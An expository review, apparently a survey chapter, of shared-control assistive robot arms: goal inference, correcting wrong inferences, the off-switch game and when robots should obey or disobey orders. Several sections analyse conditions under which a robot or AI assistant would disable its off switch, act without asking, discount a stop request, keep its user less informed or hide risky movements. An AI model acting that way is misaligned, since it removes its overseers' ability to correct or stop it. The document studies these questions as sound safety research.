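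Aronson and Short analyse a method from Javdani and colleagues that assumes users never change their goals, though they can. In this method, the robot's belief about the user's goal acts as what control engineers call a pure integrator, a system that only adds up its inputs. A constant input makes the total grow without limit, so the effort a user needs to change the robot's belief grows in proportion to the effort she spent on the first goal.

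The proposed repair is to shrink the old log-belief at every step:

new log-belief = k × old log-belief + evidence from the latest input

where k lies between 0 and 1. With k at 0.8, a push made ten steps ago counts for about a tenth of a new one, and three pushes are enough to tip the belief:

| Pushes towards the mug | Belief in the mug, nothing forgotten | Belief in the mug, k = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
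| 0 | 0.0001% | 0.2% |
| 1 | 0.0004% | 3% |
| 2 | 0.0015% | 19% |
| 3 | 0.006% | 55% |
| 10 | 50% | 99.6% |
| 11 | 80% | 99.7% |

However long she had pursued the bottle, four pushes would be enough.

Forgetting weakens the robot's assistance when her goal has not changed. With k at 0.8, the log-belief levels off at five pushes' worth of evidence. If her pushes are as clear as these, that is still 99.9%, and she loses almost nothing. But when the gripper is far from the table and each push favours a goal by only 0.6 to 0.4, the belief can never exceed 88%. A robot that waits for 90% before helping would then never help, but without forgetting it would start on the sixth push. The belief also fades while she rests, even if she stopped pushing only because her hand was tired. If an idle step counts as no evidence, ten of them lower the belief in the bottle from 99.8% to 66%.

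The right k also depends on how fast the loop runs. At fifty updates a second, a k of 0.8 halves the weight of a push in about 0.06 seconds. A k of 0.995 halves it in just under three seconds, which seems closer to how fast people change their minds about a mug. Aronson and Short did not test any value of k with users. They also suggest adding a term that responds to changes in the user's input, which would register a joystick reversal as it happened.

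A robot can also forget by allowing for the possibility that the goal has changed. *Recursive Bayesian Human Intent Recognition in Shared-Control Robotics* (Jain and Argall, 2018) treats the user's commands as observations in a probabilistic model. *I've Changed My Mind* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which the robot assumes at every step that the user may have switched goals. If it puts that chance at 5%, its belief that the user wants the bottle levels off at 98%, and two pushes towards the mug are enough to make the mug the more likely goal. However, a single accidental push lowers the belief in the bottle from 98% to 78%, so the robot is easier to redirect by accident as well as on purpose.

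*Shared Autonomy Assisted by Impedance-Driven Anisotropic Guidance Field* (2026) describes the same trade-off in a system that scores each goal with two measures of how well the user's input matches the robot's motion. Using direction alone makes the score very sensitive to noise in the input, while using only the other measure gives a smooth estimate that responds slowly to a new goal. The designer therefore has to choose how much weight to give each. That choice may be hard when the user has a tremor, because the setting that filters it out also delays the robot's response when she means to turn.

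### When the robot counts its own motion as evidence

The lag gets worse if the predictor tracks the arm instead of the joystick, because it then counts the robot's own help as evidence of the user's goal. Suppose one slip puts the odds that the woman wants the bottle at 4 to 1, and she then lets go of the joystick. The robot starts moving towards the bottle. If the predictor counts each step of that movement as another push, four steps raise the odds to 1,024 to 1.

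Pushing back may even reinforce the robot's wrong inference. With the arbitration weight at 0.75 and equal speeds, the arm keeps moving towards the bottle while she pushes towards the mug. A predictor that uses only the arm's motion then treats that movement as evidence for the bottle, even though she is resisting it.

Javdani and colleagues break this loop by updating the belief from the joystick alone. After the slip, the odds stay at 4 to 1 until she touches the joystick again, and one push towards the mug makes them even. The robot still needs the arm's position to work out which goal a push points to, but the arm's movement alone does not change the belief.

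A weaker loop remains, because help from the robot changes how people steer. Aronson and Short (2024), in *Intentional User Adaptation to Shared Control Assistance*, observed this in a computer game. Twenty-four people used the arrow keys to steer a very fast ball into drifting bubbles. They played once with direct control, once with an equal blend of their input and the robot's, and once with the robot in full control and the keys affecting only its estimate of which bubble they wanted. When they described their strategies afterwards, one response about direct control mentioned pressing keys more or less at random, compared with ten about full robot control. Responses about following the robot's lead rose from two to eighteen.

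A predictor designed on the assumption that inputs are purposeful will treat random key presses as evidence of a goal. This did no harm in the game, because every bubble was worth ten points. People popped the most bubbles when the robot was in full control. But the woman wants a particular one of the two objects, so a robot that competently fetches either may bring her the wrong one half the time.

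### Overcoming help that pulls the wrong way

Forgetting old evidence helps only if the user's goal is on the robot's list of possible goals. Aronson and Short prove that the assistance can choose only among motions that are best for some weighting of the listed goals. In open space, the assistance therefore always pulls the arm towards the region that those goals enclose, whatever the user does. If the list contains only a mug and a bottle, that region is the line between them.

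Once the arm is on that line, each belief corresponds to a point where the assistance would stop moving it. If the objects are 10 cm apart and the robot is 80% confident that the user wants the mug, that point is 2 cm from the mug. She can't see the point, but she shifts it by pushing, and the arm follows. Aronson and Short compare this to controlling a car's speed only through cruise control. If she wants a napkin on the far side of the bottle, no belief would bring the arm to it. This analysis covers only the robot's contribution, though. In a system that also mixes in her command directly, she can push the arm past the bottle, but against a steady pull.

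The other study by Aronson and Short tested whether people can redirect a robot that has inferred the wrong goal. They set up a robot arm in a public walkway at a university and invited passers-by to pick up one of two cups of sweets. The participant steered the arm horizontally, then pressed a button to make it descend and close its gripper. They gave the arm's assistance system three false goals, placed in a triangle around the cups, instead of the cups themselves, so it tended to draw the arm away from both cups.

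Each of the 30 participants made four attempts with control split equally. The researchers then adjusted the difficulty to match each person's score and gave them four more:

| Attempts | Robot's share of control (α) | Arm speed | Participants | Successful grasps | Average time when successful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First four | 0.5 | Normal | 30 | 42 of 120 (35%) | 29.9 s |
| Last four, after 0 or 1 success | 0.2 | Half | 16 | 61 of 64 (95%) | 10.6 s |
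| Last four, after 2 successes | 0.5 | Normal | 9 | 16 of 36 (44%) | 14.9 s |
| Last four, after 3 or 4 successes | 0.8 | 1.5 times normal | 5 | 10 of 20 (50%) | 26.4 s |

Every participant managed at least one grasp, so people can overcome assistance that doesn't take their goal into account. The weakest performers succeeded almost every time once their own input made up 80% of the motion. This is consistent with a low α protecting well against a wrong inference, but the arm was also moving at half speed and these participants had already practised. The study included no unassisted attempts, so it can't show how many failures the false goals caused.

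People also improved as they went along. In the later attempts of each set of four, 13 people had one more success than in the earlier ones, 13 had the same number and four had one fewer. Some described moving the joystick around at first to learn how the arm responded. A robot that treats every input as aimed at a goal would misinterpret those movements. Others found a place above a cup where the arm would stay still, and learned to hover there before descending. The false goals surrounded the cups, so their pulls on the arm could balance there. If all three false goals had been on the same side of the table, holding the arm still would probably have been harder.

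*Shared Autonomy with Learned Latent Actions*, by Jeon, Losey and Sadigh, describes a robot arm whose response to a joystick push depends on what the robot believes the user's goal is. While the robot is unsure, pushing left or right chooses between objects. Once it is confident, the same push adjusts how the gripper approaches the object it has inferred. This lets a simple joystick control a complicated arm, but a user who changes her mind after the robot has become confident may find that no push moves the arm towards the other object. Inferring the goal from her inputs alone doesn't solve this, because the robot already uses its belief about the goal to interpret them.

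The assistance in this system also pulls harder the farther the arm is from the likely goal, like a spring. Suppose pushing the joystick all the way balances the pull of a goal 4 cm away, and the mug and bottle are 10 cm apart. If the robot is certain that the user wants the bottle, she can hold the arm at most 4 cm from it, 6 cm short of the mug. She can reach the mug only after the robot's estimate of the probability that she wants it has risen to 60%.

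To keep users from being trapped at the wrong goal, Jeon and colleagues change how the robot learns what each joystick input does. It learns from demonstrations, by minimising

loss = (reconstruction error)² − λ × entropy

The reconstruction error is the gap between the demonstrated motion and the motion the robot produces. Entropy measures how evenly the available inputs are spread over the goals. It is 0 if every input leads to the bottle, 0.50 if 80% lead to the bottle and 20% to the mug, and 0.69, the maximum for two goals, if the inputs are evenly split. The designer sets λ, giving up some accuracy in reproducing the demonstrations so that the user can redirect the robot from a wrong goal.

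Jeon and colleagues tested this on simulated users who could only push a joystick left or right to choose between two coffee cups. Each user headed for the wrong cup, then switched at the 3rd, 6th or 9th step. Users who switched later could still reach the right cup with the entropy term, but got stuck near the wrong one without it. The simulated users steered almost perfectly after switching, and real users may not. In a separate study, ten people prepared food with the arm, but the study did not compare versions with and without the entropy term, so the evidence for the term comes only from simulation.

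### Goals that change during a longer task

On a longer task, a robot that forgets everything at the same rate loses useful evidence. Someone who has chopped vegetables for a salad and then decides to make a stew still needs the vegetables. Ghose and colleagues designed a method for cooking tasks in which the robot tries to work out which past actions still matter.

The robot has a list of recipes and many of the possible orders for their steps. As a person cooks, it checks whether her actions all fit a recipe on the list. If they no longer do, it infers that she has switched recipes. It then drops past actions from its history of her actions, starting with those that belong to the fewest recipes, until the rest are consistent with her latest action. It keeps up to three such histories at once, because more than one may be plausible.

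The robot also tries to make the new goal easier to recognise by favouring steps that would help with many of the remaining recipes. This leaves the person to take the steps that distinguish one recipe from another.

Ghose and colleagues tested the method on all 870 ordered pairs of 30 recipes, running each pair three times with simulated cooks. Some cooks kept to one recipe, some switched once at a random point, and some switched and made mistakes on 10% of their steps. When the cook switched, the method settled on the right recipe sooner than the Bayesian method based on Jain and Argall, and the cook and robot wasted fewer steps. When the cook never switched, both methods made their last wrong guess at about the same point, roughly halfway through.

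The only test on a physical robot involved one of the researchers, who started a berry smoothie and switched to a fruit parfait. The new method recognised the change when the researcher put yogurt in the glass instead of the blender. The Bayesian method did not recognise it until the final step. Because the researcher knew how the system worked, this demonstration is little evidence of how well it would work for someone unfamiliar with it.

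The method would need a lot of changes to run on a wheelchair arm. It requires the person and the robot to take turns, doesn't let either wait or repeat an action, and takes two to five seconds to choose each of the robot's steps. A joystick loop running at 50 updates a second would update 100 to 250 times in that period. Putting yogurt in a glass is also much clearer evidence of the user's goal than a push on a joystick, which a user with any goal might make by mistake.

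Fu and colleagues handle change by updating their particle filter's list of goals during the task. The language model that proposes the goals also receives a history of those the user has completed or rejected, so after she opens the oven, it can add putting food in it to the list. The language model runs less often than the control loop, so new goals may appear late. If the user's inputs fit nothing on the list, the robot stops assisting. For a user with an unusual goal, this may matter more than the quality of the guesses.

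### Can the user see the error in time?

All these methods rely on the user to correct the error, so she has to notice it first. If the mug and the bottle lie in almost the same direction, the arm can move most of the way toward the wrong one before the error is visible. She may also keep steering after the robot has inferred her goal correctly, because she can't tell that it has.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Legible Shared Autonomy*, use the robot's motion to show which goal it has inferred. At each step, the robot chooses the motion with the highest score on

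λ × legibility + progress towards the inferred goal

Legibility compares how likely the motion would be if the user wanted the inferred goal with how likely it would be if the user wanted the most easily confused alternative. A robot heading for a mug to the left of a bottle would swing a little further left than necessary, so that the bottle no longer looks like a plausible target.

In a computer simulation, 20 people steered a dot towards one of two targets that lay in nearly the same direction. The program paused halfway and asked whether the robot had understood them and which target it had inferred. Each person made five attempts at each setting:

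| | No legibility (λ = 0) | Medium (λ = 5) | High (λ = 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said the robot had understood them | 38% | 96% | 99% |
| Named the robot's inferred target correctly | 54% | 96% | 99% |
| Average rating for collaboration, out of 10 | 4.25 | 7.00 | 6.95 |

With no legibility, people did little better than chance at naming the target. Some rated the collaboration lower at the high setting because the robot seemed too assertive.

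Fifteen people then used a real robot arm to reach for one of two boxes 8 cm apart. Legible motion reduced their joystick effort by 27% but made the reach take 12% longer (11.1 seconds instead of 9.9). That is probably worthwhile for someone who tires easily.

These results are more informative about recognising a correct inference than about catching a wrong one, because Liu and colleagues did not test cases in which the robot was confident and mistaken. They acknowledge that legible motion with a lot of authority could make a mistaken belief harder for the user to ignore. Their rule for sharing control adds a further risk, because the robot takes over completely when the user releases the joystick. This suits a user who lets go because she is satisfied, but a user who lets go in surprise as the arm swings towards the bottle also gives the robot control of the rest of the movement.

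A robot can report its inferred goal on a screen or by voice without changing the arm's path. In *What Is My Robot Thinking?*, Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2026) added visual and spoken feedback to their earlier vision system without changing its inference or control. The simple visual version drew a box around the object the robot had inferred, and the detailed one marked every candidate with a confidence score. The simple spoken version named the new object whenever the inference changed, and the detailed one read out every candidate above 40% confidence. Twenty-five people used all four versions, the same system without feedback, and direct teleoperation to stock a shelf and to sort recycling from a cluttered table.

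All four displays increased the share of time that the robot's inferred goal matched the user's real one and reduced the number of times the inference switched. The four did not differ significantly on either measure, so naming the goal seems to be enough. Since the inference method stayed the same, the improvement must have come from how people steered. They could see how the robot interpreted a push and adjust the next one. Goal predictors usually assume that users do not respond to the assistance in this way, even though doing so helped here.

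The results for trust were less consistent. Only the simple visual display raised it significantly, and only in the recycling-sorting task, from 4.56 to 5.52 out of 7. In the shelving task, 52% of participants preferred the detailed visual display, but in the sorting task, 48% preferred the simple one and 16% the detailed one. One person said of the confidence scores in the sorting task, "I did not even look at the labels or the numbers." The spoken versions were less popular, though some people liked the short announcements because they could keep their eyes on the arm.

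The participants came from a university campus, and Belsare and colleagues list tests with people who have motor impairments as future work. It is also unclear how well the result applies to robots that accumulate evidence. The vision system in this study scores each object from the current push and the arm's position, so a user who sees the box around the wrong object doesn't have to undo a long history of pushes. On a robot that adds up every push without discounting older ones, the woman who sees a box around the bottle after ten pushes still needs eleven more to move it to the mug.

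## Why would a robot let its user overrule it?

Seeing the robot's mistake helps the woman only if the robot then lets her stop it, and a robot that plans ahead may have a reason not to. If its only aim is to deliver the mug, being stopped means failure, so a plan that prevents her from stopping it scores higher than one that lets her. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) asks what would give a robot a reason to leave its off switch alone. It proposes a robot that pursues whatever the person wants, is uncertain what that is, and treats the person's decision to stop it as evidence. Such a robot lets the woman overrule it because doing so serves her goal.

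### The off-switch game

The game has one round and two players, who share the same payoff. Suppose the gripper has closed on the mug's handle, and let U be the value to the woman of lifting the mug now. She knows U, while the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot moves first and has three options:

- lift the mug without giving her a chance to intervene, which yields U;
- switch itself off, which yields 0;
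- propose the lift and wait, so that she either allows it, which yields U, or switches the robot off, which yields 0.

A rational user allows the lift when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. Waiting therefore yields whichever is larger, U or 0, and before she answers the robot values it at the average:

value of waiting = E[max(U, 0)]

The larger of U and 0 is never less than U, so its average can't be less than E[U], the value of acting. It is never less than 0 either, so its average can't be less than the value of switching off. This gives

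E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

Waiting is strictly better than both alternatives if the robot thinks that U could be positive and could also be negative. Suppose it gives a 60% chance that the drink is ready and the lift is worth +10, and a 40% chance that the drink is still too hot and the lift is worth −10:

| | Lift is good (60%) | Lift is bad (40%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift now | +10 | −10 | 2 |
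| Switch off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Propose and wait | +10 | 0 | 6 |

Waiting is worth 4 more than acting, which is the expected harm her veto prevents. This advantage shrinks as the robot becomes more confident, but disappears only when the robot is certain. At 99% confidence, acting is worth 9.8 and waiting is worth 9.9.

The robot's incentive to defer depends on her decision carrying information about U. If a coin toss decided whether the robot was switched off, waiting would be worth 1, half the expected value of lifting, and the robot would do better to disable the switch and lift. Soares and colleagues had earlier tried to adjust a robot's rewards so that it would accept a shutdown, but at best they could make it indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off.

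### When the user makes mistakes

Suppose the woman errs with probability e, whether the lift is good or bad. Waiting is then worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e = 6 − 10e

Acting is still worth 2, so the robot does better to lift without asking once e exceeds 0.4. Few users are wrong that often, but the robot tolerates fewer mistakes as its confidence rises:

| Robot's confidence that the lift is good | Value of acting | Value of waiting | Robot stops deferring once e exceeds |
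|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 − 10e | 40% |
| 90% | 8 | 9 − 10e | 10% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 − 10e | 1% |

When the possible gain and loss are equal, the robot defers only while it thinks the user is less likely to be wrong than it is. When the possible loss is larger, it may defer even if she is more likely to be wrong. If a good lift is worth 10 and a bad lift that would scald her is worth −50, a robot that is 90% confident the lift is good expects 4 from acting and 9 − 14e from waiting for her decision, where e is the probability that she errs. It therefore waits unless she errs more than about 36% of the time.

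Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled mistakes with the noisily rational user, who allows an action with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)). In the 60% example, her error rate reaches 40% when β is about 25. With the same β and stakes of ±50, it would be only 12%, because this model makes costly mistakes rare. When the robot's belief about U follows a bell curve, they prove that

advantage of waiting = variance of U × responsiveness − |mean of U| × probability of being overruled

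Responsiveness is the average rate at which her probability of allowing the action rises with U. The last term is what the robot would expect to lose if she overruled it just as often but at random.

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, extended the game to any belief and any pattern of mistakes. The robot's best choice depends on five numbers: the probability that U is positive, the average of U when it is positive and when it is negative, and the probability that the user decides correctly in each of those cases. For an arm, the two kinds of mistake have different effects because waiting and acting differ only when she presses stop. Slow reactions don't remove the robot's reason to wait. If she misses half of the bad lifts but never stops a good one, waiting is worth 4 in the 60% example, and the robot still defers. An unreliable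 stop input can remove that reason. If a tremor sets off the stop during 70% of the good lifts, waiting is worth 1.8 even if she catches every bad one, and the robot does better to lift without asking.

Wängberg and colleagues represent a mistaken user as someone trying to minimise her own utility, so that they can treat both players as rational. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, call this counterintuitive. It seems harmless when there are only two options, since the wrong one is always the one that minimises her utility. Benavoli and colleagues also object that the robot never learns her preferences. In their version it learns from comparisons, such as which of two amounts of butter a cook prefers in a risotto, and the cook may choose at random when she can hardly tell the options apart. They still find that the robot leaves its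 off switch enabled only if it is uncertain about her utility.

Some users shouldn't have an off switch at all, such as a toddler riding to preschool in a driverless car, an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. They add that the argument for withholding the switch clearly wouldn't apply to an adult with a physical disability, because the toddler's difficulty is with reasoning. That is right about the adult's judgement, but the robot receives only what the adult's interface registers. If a sip-and-puff device confuses soft and hard puffs, the stop signal may be unreliable even though the user knows exactly what they want, and the remedy is a better stop input.

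### Assistance games

The off-switch game is a small example of an assistance game, in which a person and a robot share the person's payoff, which only she knows. Benavoli and colleagues list three principles behind the framework: the robot's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, it starts out uncertain about them, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues first called the framework cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. In an older model, by Fern and colleagues, an assistant helps someone whose goal is hidden but whose actions it can observe. *The Oversight Game* (2025) notes that finding the best help is computationally intractable in general, even when every action has a predictable result. In an assistance game, the person can also choose her actions with the robot in mind, so she might exaggerate a push to make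 her goal clear. According to work cited in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2025), a robot that learns and acts under a single policy can also develop useful habits such as asking questions. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) models shutdown as an assistance game in which the person sends a shutdown instruction along with her preferences.

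### How fragile is the incentive?

The robot has an incentive to wait for its user's decision only if it is uncertain about her goal, she knows better than it does, it can consult her easily, and its initial beliefs give some probability to her true goal. Critics call this form of corrigibility fragile because small, realistic changes to the game-theoretic model can remove one of these conditions.

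Making a robot more uncertain so that it defers can also make it less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated robots that were more or less uncertain than their evidence justified, and found that the robots produced the most value when their uncertainty matched the evidence. More uncertainty gave a robot more reason to wait but made it worse at choosing what to propose, and the loss was greater when it had more options. Extra uncertainty would probably reduce the performance of an arm that could fetch any of twenty objects more than that of an arm choosing between a mug and a bottle.

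Asking also burdens the user, and an arm that asked before every small movement would be useless. Garber and colleagues point out that the main results depend on asking being no burden at all. In the 60% example, waiting gains 4, so asking is worthwhile if the burden on the woman is less than 4. At 99% confidence, waiting gains only 0.1, and almost any interruption would outweigh that.

The game exaggerates this problem, because its robot must either ask first or act without giving her a chance to intervene. A real arm can start slowly and let her stop it at any point. If she can see where it is heading and react before it does any harm, the robot can treat her silence as permission, which takes her little effort. The robot then needs to ask outright only before steps that are hard to interrupt, such as tipping the mug.

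Another difficulty arises when the robot can make more than one offer. Suppose it expects to help throughout a meal, and she tells it to switch off when it proposes to lift the mug. It thinks there is an even chance that she would value having the bottle at 10, and that otherwise she would refuse it. Switching off is worth 0, but staying on and proposing the bottle is worth 5 on average. The robot will leave the mug alone, but it has a reason not to shut down. Adding a response that means "not that" fixes this. If she presses stop when she could have chosen "not that", the robot can infer that nothing else it might offer is worth having either. This is an argument for giving the arm separate inputs for "not this object" and "stop altogether", although it has few inputs to spare.

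Over many rounds, the user may also have to judge longer plans. She can probably tell whether the gripper should close now, but she is more likely to be wrong about a twenty-step plan for laying the table. The more mistakes she makes, the weaker the robot's incentive to defer to her. Splitting the plan into small proposals keeps her error rate low but interrupts her more often.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a limitation of their game, in which the robot can learn about U only from the person's decision. A robot with other sources might disable its off switch, gather the information, and then decide for itself. For example, a robotic arm could ignore its user's stop signal while its camera checked a mug for steam. *The Veto Variable* (2026) concludes that deference depends on both where the robot can get its information and whether its confidence is justified.

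The starting belief is the hardest condition to check, because the robot is equally certain whether it has learned what the woman wants or ruled that out from the start. Suppose she errs 5% of the time, and the robot gives a 1% chance that the lift is bad. One stop raises that chance to 16%, and a second raises it to 78% if her mistakes are independent of each other. But if the robot's model leaves no room for a bad lift, the chance stays at 0% however often she stops it, and the robot treats every stop as a mistake. It also has no reason to wait for her, because it values acting at 10 and waiting at 9.5. This could happen to the robot whose list contains only a mug and a bottle when she wants a napkin.

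### When the robot sees something the user can't

The woman knows what she wants, but the robot's wrist camera may show what is inside the mug when she can't see it. Garber and colleagues studied a game in which the person and the robot each have information the other lacks. They found that the robot sometimes does best by not deferring, even when the person is perfectly rational.

In their main example, an assistant writes code to delete some files. The user knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The assistant knows whether the code suits the legacy version or the modern one. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0:

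| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user can base her decision only on her version. Running the code is worth −1 on average with version 1.0, so she refuses, and +2 with version 2.0, so she agrees. Always asking is therefore worth 1 on average. The assistant does better if it runs legacy code at once, which is worth 1 on average, and asks only about modern code. The user can then infer from the question that the code is modern, and she agrees only if she has version 2.0. Asking about modern code is worth 2.5 on average, so the whole policy is worth 1.75.

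Giving the user better information can make the assistant defer to her less. In a variant with three possible version numbers, the assistant always asks before running code if the user sees only the first digit of hers. If she sees the whole number, it runs one kind of code without asking, and the expected payoff rises from 1 to 1.33. Garber and colleagues also prove that the assistant can defer less when it is allowed to send more messages but still can't convey everything it knows.

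If the assistant can tell the user everything it has observed, however, always deferring is optimal again. In the file example, she would agree only when the code matched her version, and asking every time would be worth 2. For a robot arm, this suggests showing the user what the camera sees before asking. By the same theorem, the robot would never need to defer if the user could tell it everything she knew, but a two-axis joystick carries far too little information for that.

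Garber and colleagues found cases in which giving a user better information lowers the payoff because she doesn't consider why the robot chose to ask. The robot could then have an incentive to keep her less informed. They leave open how often these cases arise outside constructed examples.

Garber and colleagues argue that a user may have reason to object even to a policy that is best for her by definition, because the payoff used to define "best" may not include everything she wants. If it counts only whether she gets her drink, and she also wants to decide for herself when the mug moves, the optimal robot overrides something she cares about.

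### Discounting a request to stop

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, argues that a robot's uncertainty about its user's preferences doesn't guarantee that it will defer to her. His example is an assistant that can book an expensive hotel for its user. The assistant assigns equal probability to every value the booking could have for her between −10 and 90, so booking without asking has an expected value of 40. Asking first has an expected value of 40.5 if her answer always reflects what she wants. If her answer misleads the assistant with probability e, the expected value of asking falls to 40.5 − 41e, and the assistant should book without asking once e exceeds about 1.2%. Mishearing or self-deception could easily cause that many errors.

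Neth distinguishes listening from deferring. An assistant that defers commits itself to the user's answer, whereas one that only listens can hear "no" and book anyway. The argument that free information can't hurt might therefore support listening, but it doesn't support deferring. If her answers are misleading 2% of the time, an assistant that only listens would book whatever she said, so listening is worth 40 and deferring slightly less.

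Neth also doubts that a robot will always choose to listen to its user. The theorem that free information never hurts assumes that the robot maximises expected value and is certain that it will update its beliefs by Bayes' rule. A robot designed to guard against the worst case can fail to maximise expected value, and may avoid information because it might be misled. Exact updating is intractable for large problems, so a robot may also be unsure that it will update correctly. This worry about updating seems less pressing for a robot arm choosing between two objects, where the update takes a few multiplications.

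Misleading signals matter more for the arm. Defenders can reply that a robot should sometimes discount an unreliable signal, as Milli and colleagues argue in their work on obedience. Neth accepts that this makes sense when the robot's starting belief is reasonable. But the off-switch game was supposed to spare designers from specifying a person's preferences correctly. If deference depends on the starting belief, designers have to get that belief right instead, which may be just as difficult.

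Thorstad defends the approach because a request to stop is itself evidence of serious harm, especially if people can express how strongly they object. He has in mind AI systems that could cause a catastrophe, but the reasoning also applies to a robotic arm carrying hot tea. In Neth's example, the worst possible outcome is a slightly disappointing hotel. Suppose the assistant also allows a 1% chance of a disaster worth −1,000, and takes that 1% from the good outcomes. Acting is then worth about 30 and asking about 40 − 51e, so the assistant defers as long as the user's answers mislead it less than 21% of the time. This reply works better against the example than against Neth's general argument, since the willingness to defer still comes from the assistant's starting belief.

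Thorstad adds that a robot can have a preference for honouring the request itself. He compares this to his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when he asks. An arm with preferences like these would stop when the woman told it to, even if it still rated lifting the mug as the best action. Its deference would depend less on its estimate of how reliable she was.

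### Earned deference and the stop button

In the off-switch game, the robot defers to the user's signal because it is informative. A hard-wired stop button that halts the motors through a circuit the planning software can't alter will stop the arm whatever the robot believes about the mug or the user's reliability. It therefore works even when the robot is certain but wrong and has no incentive to defer.

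| | Incentive to defer | Hard-wired stop button |
|---|---|---|
| Robot is confident and wrong | May ignore the user | Stops if she presses in time |
| Robot is unsure what she wants | Asks before acting | Carries on until she presses |
| She presses by accident | May recognise the slip | Stops anyway |
| What it mainly protects | Her goal | Her authority to overrule |

The button protects her only if she can reach it and notices the error. It gives the robot no reason to pause before a risky lift, show her what it is about to do, or keep the button within her reach. Stopping can also be unsafe. An arm that freezes while tilting hot tea over her lap may do more harm than one that levels the mug first, so designers have to decide what the arm should do if she presses the button while the gripper is holding something.

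Many robot arms have no incentive to resist a stop because their planners don't represent the possibility. The distance-based planner that Javdani and colleagues tested, for example, had no way to plan around a stop button. Wängberg and colleagues list this kind of ignorance among the proposed routes to corrigibility, alongside indifference to shutdown, a preference for shutdown, and uncertainty about the user's goal. Incentives matter once a robot predicts its user's interventions. Without tampering with the stop button, a robot rewarded for finishing tasks uninterrupted might learn to make its riskiest movements where the user can't see them.

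Designers can also build deference into the robot's rewards. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* proves that a small set of built-in rewards guarantees corrigibility in an adapted version of the game by Garber and colleagues. One of these rewards penalises moves that permanently remove future options. Such designs can reduce performance. Thorstad shows this with agents that Cullen and colleagues trained to have no preference between longer and shorter runs. In one of his examples, pressing a button extends a game from two steps to five and lets the agent collect more coins. An ordinary agent learns to press it, while Cullen and colleagues' agents choose at random between the short and long runs.

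For an assistive arm, making a stop easy to undo may be an easier improvement. In the off-switch game, a stop is worth 0, as if the woman had lost the drink for good. If she can resume with one input, an accidental stop only delays her briefly. Take a robot that is 99% confident and a user who errs 5% of the time. If every accidental stop cancels the lift, waiting is worth 9.4 and acting 9.8, so the robot acts without giving her the choice. If an accidental stop loses 1 instead of the lift's full value, waiting is worth about 9.85, and the robot defers. She can then press the button when she only suspects a problem, and the robot has less reason to second-guess her.

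## When should a robot disobey an order to serve its user better?

An order to stop leaves the robot little to interpret. In most orders, though, the user picks one action from many and can pick badly. Milli and colleagues analysed a robot that learns a person's preferences from her orders and disobeys an order when it expects another action to suit those preferences better.

### Obedience and autonomy advantage

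In their model, the person gives an order in each round, and the robot then carries out either that order or another action. As in an assistance game, the two share a reward that depends on her preferences, and the robot can learn these only from her orders, some of which may be bad. The reward for an action is a weighted sum:

reward = θ₁ × feature 1 + θ₂ × feature 2 + ...

A feature is a measurable property of the action, such as how close the mug ends up to her hand. The weights θ represent how much she cares about each feature. Most of the analysis treats the rounds as independent, so the robot only has to choose the best action for the current round.

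Besides obedience, the probability that the robot follows her order, Milli and colleagues measure autonomy advantage, the extra reward the robot can expect by acting on its own estimate:

autonomy advantage = E[reward for the robot's action − reward for the ordered action]

Suppose the right object is worth 10 and the wrong one 0, and the woman with the wheelchair arm orders the right one 90% of the time. If the robot's errors are independent of hers, three possible robots compare as follows:

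| Robot | Average reward | Autonomy advantage | Obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always obeys | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| Knows her preferences exactly | 10 | 1 | 90% |
| Picks the wrong object in 20% of rounds | 8 | −1 | 74% |

The advantage is zero in every round where the robot obeys, so it can be positive only if the robot sometimes disobeys. But disobeying can also leave the user worse off.

### Why the best robot always obeys only a perfect user

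The optimal robot picks the action with the highest expected reward, given everything it has learned from the user's orders. It can always obey, and it disobeys only when it expects another action to bring a higher reward. So if its beliefs are sound, its expected advantage over obeying can't be negative in any round.

Milli and colleagues prove that this robot always obeys if and only if the person is perfectly rational. If she never makes a mistake, each order rules out any preferences under which another action would have been better. The ordered action is then the best one under all the remaining preferences, so the robot obeys. If she does make mistakes, and the robot's initial beliefs don't exclude her true preferences, the robot eventually learns those preferences well enough to catch some of her mistakes.

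In the long run, a robot whose estimate settles on its user's true preferences approaches the largest possible advantage over an obedient robot, and follows her orders only when they are the best available. A user who makes more mistakes has more to gain from such a robot, but her preferences take longer to learn because her orders are weaker evidence. If she is right 90% of the time and always wants the same object, three consistent orders raise the robot's confidence from 50% to over 99%. If she is right 70% of the time, it needs six.

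### Giving the first order the benefit of the doubt

A robot that has seen few orders can easily be wrong about what its user wants, so Milli and colleagues studied which ways of estimating preferences make a robot obedient early on. A maximum-likelihood robot adopts the preferences that make the user's orders so far most probable, and ignores any prior belief about what she is likely to want. Milli and colleagues prove that, if the user is noisily rational, this robot is at least as obedient to the first order as any other robot that acts on an estimate of her preferences.

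The proof relies on the fact that noisily rational users make fewer mistakes when they care more. If some set of weights makes the ordered action the best one, then multiplying those weights by a large enough number raises the probability of the order above one half. No other action can then be as probable, and in this model the most probable action is also the one with the highest reward. So the robot obeys. (The designer has to cap the size of the weights, because otherwise the probability keeps rising and there is no best estimate.)

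In an earlier example, the robot still headed for the bottle after one push towards the mug, because the woman had usually chosen the bottle before. A maximum-likelihood robot that treated the push as her first order would go to the mug, even if the push was a slip, because she is more likely to push towards the mug if she wants it than if she wants the bottle.

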